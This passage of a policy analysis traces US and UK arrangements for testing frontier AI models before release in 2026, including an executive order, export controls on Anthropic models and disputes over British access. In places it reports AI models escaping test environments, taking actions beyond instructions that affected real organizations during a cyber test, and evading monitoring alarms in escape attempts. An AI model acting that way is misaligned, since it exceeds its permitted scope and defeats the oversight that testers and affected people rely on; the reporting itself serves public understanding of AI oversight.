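Four weeks after NIST had presented CAISI as industry's first contact in government, Trump signed an order that gave the most important new testing work to other agencies. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), put the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) in charge. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a review of advanced models. The Commerce Department, through NIST's director, was only to be consulted. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, notes that a draft from May had left the Commerce Secretary out of even the consultation.

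The order describes a process with several steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government assesses the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks with a classified set of tests, and the director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether the model passes the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
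4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the model is released to partners, which may be well before the public launch. If a developer planned to release its model to twenty banks and utilities on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would also comply. According to BGR, the May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14.

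The second step is difficult in practice because officials need to test a model, or see good test results, before they can decide whether it is covered, but the 30-day access applies only to covered models. Some access must therefore come earlier, on terms the order does not specify. Developers cannot determine for themselves whether a model is covered because the tests are classified, although the agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

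"Covered frontier model" is narrower than the "major new models" of 2024 because it depends only on cyber capability. A model that could give dangerous help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, though the memoranda would still apply to it.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models, and a later clause says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. The new process therefore has about as little legal force as the memoranda. The Congressional Research Service noted that, as is usual with voluntary arrangements, a major developer could decline to take part and 30 days might be too short to find problems. It also warned participating companies to expect more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data.

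### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On Friday 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration used the Commerce Department's export-control powers against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced models. These powers gave it stronger control over a model than either the order or the memoranda did. The public lost access to both models worldwide within ninety minutes, according to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a sworn statement by a lawyer at the advocacy group Protect Democracy.

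The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones and had to shut out everyone. The department later let organizations on an undisclosed list use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the controls completely on 30 June, after 18 days.

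Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that Amazon's report of a jailbreak apparently triggered the decision, and criticized the government for acting without any formal test or agreed threshold. The decision does not seem to have come from the institute's testing. Anthropic had a renegotiated memorandum with one part of the Commerce Department when the department used other powers to take its product off the market. Nothing NIST has said about the memorandum suggests that it offered any protection against this, and such a promise would have been surprising in a research agreement.

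Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said that officials had requested this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Altman's post that day, which began "Bad news" and said that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. On 8 July, before the framework under Executive Order 14409 existed, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad release.

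OpenAI held back a general release for twelve days because officials asked, a much larger effect on a launch than any the public record shows from the memoranda. Anthropic had launched the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 despite the institutes' findings.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August 2026 that the agencies had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline. According to The Next Web, it did not disclose what the framework contained, which companies had seen it or when they would start using it. The tests and thresholds are classified, and the White House decided to keep the framework private even though it is not classified. On 4 August, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

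Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from unnamed people who had been briefed on those meetings and spoke to Axios. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition
- it leaves out open models, and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released
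- during the 30-day review, the models would be held in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did
- officials from several agencies would carry out the review
- the government encouraged companies to share models close to their final form, not early versions.

The logs and access limits improve on the public terms of the memoranda, in which NIST did not mention security. They address developers' obvious worry that a valuable model would be easier to steal from the government than from them.

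Leaving out open models is harder to justify on security grounds. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall them. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, which the developer can still fix or withdraw. The institute can examine open models as soon as they appear, as it did with Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, but by then a bad result cannot change the release. The administration may have wanted to avoid slowing down American open models while Chinese competitors released theirs freely. Chinese developers would probably not submit models to Washington under any framework.

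The preference for nearly finished models gives testers something close to what customers will use, but it shares the memoranda's weakness in covering models used inside a company. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and got into Hugging Face's servers, as El-Mallawany recounts. A review that starts 30 days before a release to partners would come too late for such an incident. The order allows but does not require a developer to approach the government about a model under development.

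The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News, or by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner listed several unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether a participating company can still share its models with foreign governments.

Protect Democracy sued for the text on 1 September. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an early court order, because it expected records released on the usual schedule to arrive after Congress had finished debating a related cybersecurity law. It had sent its requests to the agencies on 7 August. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The White House science office would not accept a request as an email attachment and asked for the text to be pasted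 into the message. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, had not acknowledged the requests by the time of the suit.

Even a complete victory would reveal the current memoranda only if an agency had treated them as part of the framework, for instance because they set the terms on which companies take part.

### Continuation or licensing

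Commentators disagree about whether the 2026 review extended the voluntary practice that began with the memoranda or replaced it with what is in effect a licensing system.

The Congressional Research Service concluded that Executive Order 14409 broadly continued an approach based on voluntary evaluations, partnerships with industry and agencies' existing powers. In May, before the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, had argued that this approach was already enough because Anthropic and OpenAI had been submitting models since 2024, other leading developers had just joined them, and companies could agree to share models with new capabilities a few weeks before release. The think tank feared that future administrations would use a formal checkpoint as a political weapon. The order's 30-day window looks much like the think tank's proposal, except that the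 NSA decides which models are covered.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit without an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. On this view, courts would quickly block an attempt to do so, and the word "voluntary" accurately describes the limits of the president's power.

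The opposing case rests on what officials did in June and July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that three steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. The government had removed one company's models from the market, then asked its main competitor to limit a launch, and then let that launch go ahead. A company that has watched this happen will not feel free to refuse the next request. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), a geopolitical risk assessment, also described a shift toward licensing and warned that it would slow American companies and help Chinese ones. Transformer called the result "the worst version" of a licensing system because officials had acted after release and without stated criteria.

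Adam Conner, the think tank's vice president for technology policy, wrote both its article and the one in the legal publication Lawfare that uses the same phrase, "de facto" licensing, so there are fewer separate critics than the number of articles suggests. He allowed that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits. He argued that, because outsiders cannot read the criteria, the government could approve a favored company's model and hold back a competitor's without having to explain the difference.

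The framework is not a license in the ordinary sense, because a release without permission would not be unlawful, so the continuity reading is correct about the law. But this is less reassuring than it seems, because the Commerce Department did not rely on the order when it acted against Anthropic. It used its existing export-control powers and lifted the controls before a court could do much about them. One company, Legion LegalTech, filed a complaint describing the shutdown on 23 June, and the controls were lifted a week later. A developer facing an 18-day suspension of its best product has a strong reason to comply, regardless of its chances in court.

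The critics' description was therefore closer to the truth for OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Whether it describes a lasting system is less certain, because the evidence is one export-control order and one delayed launch, both from before the framework was finished. A stronger test would be whether a company faced consequences for declining the review or launching before the 30 days were up, but no such case is on the public record.

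The disagreement matters for the memoranda because it concerns the consequences of refusing to share a model. In August 2024 a developer that withheld a model from the US institute risked some bad press. After June 2026 it also had to consider that the Commerce Department might cut off its customers. That risk may have made the memoranda more effective, independently of their wording.

### The US institute in late 2026

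The institute that signed the memoranda had unstable leadership and little money during this period. In April 2026 the administration chose a former Anthropic researcher as CAISI's director and reversed the decision within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported on 21 July that his replacement, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had taken over as acting head. The center still had no permanent head in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI was among those asking policymakers to give the center more money and support.

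By 12 October, CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains that the president prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and that an order directed the whole executive branch to adopt it.

Its publications had largely stopped by then, though the exact date is disputed. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). He wanted publication to resume, and *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) presented resumption as a matter of American competitiveness.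 Yet on 17 July NIST released a full assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with open weights, including how well it resisted jailbreaks. By November ABC News reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

One explanation is that the restriction applied first, or mainly, to American models. The assessments of DeepSeek V4 and then GLM-5.2 both covered Chinese systems that CAISI could download without permission. But the institute's full reports on new OpenAI and Anthropic models had apparently stopped by 2025, well before anyone reported an instruction to stop.

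Jake Taylor, whom El-Mallawany identifies as CAISI's founding director, argued in August 2026 that the government should build public, standardized tools for testing models. He said that trusted, independent standards were worth the risk of disclosing some information.

Control of the center was moving toward the White House at the same time. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, said on 12 October that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center, which may be why Budd sent his letter to them and not to the Commerce Department. A White House official attributed the move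 to poor coordination with the department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics of the arrangement fear that political appointees could soften or bury a finding that embarrassed a favored company. Supporters think the center might get more influence, and perhaps more money, from being near the president. Both could be right. A test result is more likely to affect a launch if the person who reads it can call the company's chief executive with the president's authority, but it is also more likely to be changed for reasons unrelated to the test. A company might also now hesitate to send the center an unflattering internal document if the same officials help decide when its model can launch.

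### Whether the memoranda still operate

Neither NIST nor the companies appear to have announced an end to the renegotiated memoranda, and none of them has explained how the memoranda fit with the framework. The memoranda probably still operate in some form. In late November 2026, NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* listed establishing "voluntary agreements" with private developers and evaluators among the center's duties. Reuters said the center had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, but did not say what that role was.

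The same page suggests a division of labor. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Executive Order 14409 assigns the classified cyber tests to the NSA and its partner agencies. If officials follow both documents, the two arrangements overlap only in part.

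| | Renegotiated memoranda | 2026 review framework |
|---|---|---|
| Main agency | CAISSI | Several, with the NSA deciding which models are covered |
| Models | New models of companies that signed, apparently of any kind | Closed models above a classified threshold |
| Risks | National security, including biology and chemistry | Mainly cyberattacks |
| Time before release | Not public | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
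| After release | Further assessment | No further testing publicly described |
| Text | Unpublished | Unpublished |

Suppose Anthropic has two models ready, a flagship with exceptional hacking skills and a smaller model with extra training in biology. The flagship would go through the framework, and CAISI might also test it, as part of that review or separately under the memorandum. The biology model would probably fall below the cyber threshold, so the memorandum would be the only standing arrangement for a federal test of it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have much reason to end a memorandum that covers such cases and has flexible terms.

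In May 2026, however, NIST said that the agreements supported classified testing. The NSA may since have taken over that work, or CAISSI may contribute to it while leading only the unclassified part. The framework may also rely on the memoranda for its legal terms with developers. It needs rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and security for every company that takes part, and five developers had already agreed to such terms with CAISI, or at least to terms that made testing possible. If so, the memoranda have become more important since 2024, but their role is to supply the legal terms for carrying out other agencies' decisions.

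## The British institute's voluntary access compared, 2023 to 2026

The British institute tested leading unreleased models months before the US institute signed its first agreement with a developer. It had no known access agreement with any company at the time, so its experience gives some idea of how much access the companies would have given the US institute without the memoranda.

### The promises of 2023 and the first complaints

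Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the first promise in June 2023, before the institute existed. He said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. That November he hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and launched the institute. There, a group of governments and leading developers agreed that governments should take part in testing new models before and after deployment.

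The Bletchley agreement was voluntary and referred to governments in general, so a company could argue that it had met its commitment by working with one government. The companies soon began to ask which government that should be.

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that developers were pressing the British institute for details of its tests, including how long they would take and how feedback would work. NIST did not specify these details in its August 2024 announcement either. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given the institute access to their forthcoming models, and that Anthropic had released its latest models in March without a British test. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had allowed anything close to testing before release.

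Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement, and that his company was working with the British institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. Company insiders also feared setting a precedent that other countries would want to follow.

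Politico relied partly on unnamed sources, but its report is consistent with the institute's own account. By the time of its fourth progress report in May 2024, half a year after Bletchley, the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment. That was a modest result for an institute with several times the budget of its American counterpart.

### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic changed its practice within two months of Clark's remark, giving the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before the model's release in June 2024. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes the company as saying that the British institute had shared its results with the US institute "as part of a Memorandum of Understanding".

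The British and US governments had signed that memorandum on 1 April 2024. According to FedScoop, it covered joint work on research and guidance, with the aim of a common approach to testing. Anthropic was not a party to it. The company announced the sharing itself, so it presumably agreed to it, but no public document shows what Anthropic and the British institute had agreed about the test.

The arrangement gave American officials findings about an unreleased model with very little effort on their part, but it did not give them access to the model. If the British staff had run 50 biology questions and the Americans wanted results on 20 others, they would have had to ask the British to run them, presumably with Anthropic's permission. The Americans also could not examine the model's failures themselves for signs of a faulty test setup, a problem that mattered a good deal when both institutes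 tested o1 that winter.

The American memoranda removed this dependence. The timing also suited the companies, because the two institutes had already agreed to work together. A developer could give both institutes the same model and receive one set of joint feedback, which partly answered Clegg's complaint about jumping through hoops.

### Britain's memoranda with the companies

Britain later signed memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025), and published all three. They are a different kind of document from the American ones. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed them to attract investment and bring AI into public services, and the institute's work is only one of several subjects they cover.

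The OpenAI text is short enough to read in a few minutes. The UK government and the company say that they will look for ways to use AI models in the civil service and help small businesses. They will also explore OpenAI's part in AI Growth Zones, areas that Britain has set aside for data centers. The fourth and last section, headed "technical information exchange", deals with safety. In it the two sides say that they will work together to understand the capabilities and security risks of models and to reduce those risks. This "may include":

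- expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with the institute, with a new program for sharing technical information
- improving knowledge of models' capabilities and risks across the government
- exploring joint safety research
- developing safeguards together.

The British document does not say that OpenAI will supply a model, before or after release, and even the information-sharing program is only a possibility. NIST's one-sentence description of the American memoranda, which mentions "access to major new models", is more specific about testing than anything in the British document.

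The memorandum ends with the statement that it is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". The last phrase leaves room for a separate contract between OpenAI and the government, perhaps on confidentiality, that the memorandum would not affect. The words "existing partnership" show that OpenAI and the institute already had some arrangement in July 2025. By then the institute had received early versions of o1-preview, o1, o3 and o4-mini. The terms of that access, if they were written down, are probably in papers that Britain has not published.

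Publishing the British text was still useful, because anyone can see that it contains no duty to provide models and that OpenAI would not break it by withholding one. Outsiders cannot check whether the American memoranda contain such a duty.

Google DeepMind went somewhat further than OpenAI. When it announced its agreement with the British institute in December 2025, it said the partnership would include access to its proprietary models for joint research, though such access need not come before a model's launch.

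### The two arrangements side by side

The table compares the two countries' dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic. The word "known" appears in several rows because either institute may have signed undisclosed documents.

| | US institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Signed instrument | A memorandum with each company, specifically on research, testing and access | A general partnership memorandum between each company and the institute's parent department |
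| Date | 29 August 2024; renegotiated by May 2026 | Anthropic, February 2025; OpenAI, July 2025 |
| Access before the first known signature | None known, only British results | Yes, from both companies |
| Published text | No | Yes |
| Legal force | Probably none | None, according to the OpenAI text |
| Form of access | Working versions in 2024; by 2026, "frequently" versions with reduced safeguards | Versions with guardrails removed, safeguard prototypes and internal documents by 2025; models with safeguards off in 2026 |
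| Timing | Before and after release; no public minimum | Before and after release; no public minimum |
| Publication of results | Two joint reports in 2024, then apparently no full reports on new models from either company | Two joint reports in 2024, and further results on named models in 2026 |
| Annual budget | $10 million in 2024 and 2026 | About $65 million in 2024; roughly $80 million in 2026 |
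| Staff | No reliable figure | Roughly 20 to 30 in 2024, going by the CSIS estimate for established institutes |

The British budget for 2026 is an estimate based on the one-to-eight ratio that ABC News reported. By that estimate, the gap has widened slightly since 2024, although most of the companies are American.

Funding probably explains much of the difference in publication and depth. In the summer of 2025, the British institute sent OpenAI a dozen detailed reports on a filter. Developers get more from a tester who can do that than from one who can spare two people for a week, and they are more likely to invite the more useful tester back.

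The British institute has also kept publishing results that companies may not welcome. In 2026 it reported on the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, the institute had estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and shortened this to 4.7 months the following February. Both new models substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Estimating such a trend requires running the same tests on successive models, so a missing model leaves a gap that later access may not fill.

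The institute's most awkward publication, on 4 August 2026, concerned its own conduct as well as a company's model. It reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions during a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards for general release were off, and the institute had deliberately left the internet connected, which was then its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations.

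A tester can learn more from a version with its safeguards off, but that version can also do more damage if the tester makes a mistake. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic published its own investigation on 23 October, alongside a separate report from the institute, so the public could compare the developer's account with the tester's. No comparable pair of documents exists for any test under the American memoranda.

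### What the signatures changed

Signing the memoranda appears to have changed very little. The British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no known access agreement. It then received o1-preview, the upgraded Claude and o1 alongside the US institute, although only the US institute had announced memoranda with the companies. In 2025 OpenAI described deeper work on safeguards with the British institute than with the American one.

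In late 2024, the United States had about the same access to models as Britain, despite its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests that a signed memorandum was not what persuaded a company to hand over a model.

The first of two good objections to this argument is that Britain may have had agreements all along, at least on confidentiality, as the phrase "existing partnership" in the OpenAI text suggests. The comparison would then be between a country that announced its agreements and one that did not, so it could not show whether having agreements matters.

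The other objection is that the two institutes started from different positions. Britain had public promises from June and November 2023, a larger budget and some experience of testing models before release. The US institute had not begun such testing by the end of July 2024, but it had early access to o1-preview by 12 September. A memorandum may therefore have saved the Americans months of argument about access, even if the British did not need one.

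The second objection is more convincing, because it fits the dates and does not depend on undisclosed documents. But it supports only the claim that the American memoranda saved time with companies that were already willing. The 2024 record contains no case of a company that wanted to refuse access but granted it because it had signed.

The British experience before any agreement was signed also suggests that a public promise may not be enough. Sunak had announced early access in June 2023, yet ten months later OpenAI and Anthropic had apparently still not provided it. The changes in the spring and summer of 2024 were mostly practical. The institute had hired people who could run the tests, the two governments had agreed to cooperate, and the companies had worked out with the institute how a test would go. None of this required a formal memorandum with a company, although writing the terms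 down would have helped in working out the testing arrangements.

Neither country's memoranda appear to have had legal force, so legal force cannot explain any difference between the countries. A better explanation is that the companies gave access when they found the tester useful and nobody important objected. There were no objections from anyone important in the first two and a half years after Bletchley.

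### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners only. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that only American organizations had received it for vetting, and that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the British institute. The story came from the Financial Times. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Ross Kelly, 2026) described fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

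Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of US organizations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. The company seems to have been waiting for permission. After the June export controls, it had an obvious reason to be careful about sending its next model to a foreign government.

The British institute lost more here than it would have with an ordinary product, because Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale and the institute's staff could not fall back on a public version. The nearest substitute was Fable 5.1. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. A tester limited to Fable would run into refusals on questions in those fields that Mythos would answer.

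On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until US authorities had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Ross Kelly (2026) connected the request to that week's releases. The institute could still use the public versions of those models, but it would have missed the chance to find problems before launch.

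Politico reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) notes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, which makes it more reliable than a single leak. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

A senior US official gave Politico two reasons for the White House request. The first was that the government wanted to make sure American systems were safe before partners received the models, and the second was that the developers were "American companies". The official added that Washington treated every new frontier model this way. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports the security reason.

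The security argument has some merit. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, the government might reasonably want to repair its own networks before anyone shares the model abroad. The British institute had also disclosed a serious testing accident seven weeks earlier, though the official did not cite it. But the argument is weak for a model such as Opus 5.5 once the public can use it.

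The claim about a standing policy is harder to reconcile with events. Jones reported that the British institute tested OpenAI's Astra in the first week of September, the week OpenAI released it. OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capability as "critical", so officials are unlikely to have overlooked it. The policy may still have existed if the Americans had finished testing Astra first, because the request was only to wait for US testing. It may also have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

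Even a request to wait can prevent the British institute from testing a model before launch. If a developer has a nearly finished model 40 days before launch and American officials use the full 30 days that the 2026 review framework allows, the British institute has ten days left. If the model is ready only 25 days before launch and the Americans use all 25, the British institute gets access no earlier than customers do. The developer could delay the launch, but no published term in either country requires it to.

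Reporters also disagree about why Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the White House's order led to the restriction, but Anthropic had released the model more than three weeks before anybody reported the request. Butcher's account fits these dates if officials had made the same request privately by the start of September, which Anthropic's reference to the US government makes plausible. Otherwise, Anthropic restricted the model on its own initiative. The public evidence does not settle which explanation is correct, and the answer affects how much blame Anthropic deserves.

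### The British response

The British government's public response was restrained. The Cabinet Office told reporters that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic, to make models safer". Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it did not have access to Anthropic's model. But according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused private concern in Whitehall and inside the institute.

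Britain had little to enforce. It had signed a memorandum with each company, but in the OpenAI memorandum the company did not promise access to any models, and the text was expressly not legally binding. If a minister had cited the "existing partnership" and the companies' 2023 promises, either company could have accurately replied that it had not broken any commitment.

A stronger agreement might have helped a little. The White House made a request in September, and a company with a binding duty to give Britain a model by a certain date could have cited that duty when declining. It could not have used the same excuse against a formal export control. A company that had just lost 18 days of sales to such a control would probably not have wanted to risk angering the government over a British contract.

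On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, says that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

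Butcher adds that the restored access also covered Google DeepMind. Earlier reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so either the request had been wider than people knew or the Telegraph was describing a general permission. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and it had given the British institute access before the others did. If the US government could delay access to its models too, its London base offered little protection.

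Narayan did not publicly soften his position in return. He was due to say in a speech on 12 October that developers must strengthen their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. He also planned to announce changes to a cybersecurity bill that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report breaches involving AI. Those measures would help Britain learn about incidents after they happened, but would not give the institute any right to access models before their release.

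### Mythos 5.2

The Telegraph's report alone would be thin evidence that access had resumed, but Anthropic's next release adds support. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, 29 days after the report. Mowshowitz's review of the accompanying system card, the company's technical account of the model, includes a section on tests by the British institute.

On 2 December the institute published its own findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its pre-deployment testing and warns that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5.2 the institute tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. Anthropic had therefore given the institute one of the most revealing forms of access by early November, after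 giving it no Mythos model in September.

The institute named Mythos 5.2 and published an unflattering result for it. In the weakest of the institute's simulated test environments, 45% of the model's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Restored access evidently did not bar the institute from publishing criticism. The institute also reported results for a newer model, code-named Derwent, without identifying its developer, which suggests that at least one company was sharing a model it had not yet announced.

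The scope of the reversal is still unclear. Anthropic may have supplied Mythos 5.2 to both governments at once, as it did with the upgraded Claude in 2024, or to the British only after the Americans had finished. If Anthropic waited for the October reversal, the British institute had at most about four weeks before launch. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the unpublished 2026 review framework lets companies share models with foreign governments, so Britain may have a lasting exemption or only temporary permission.
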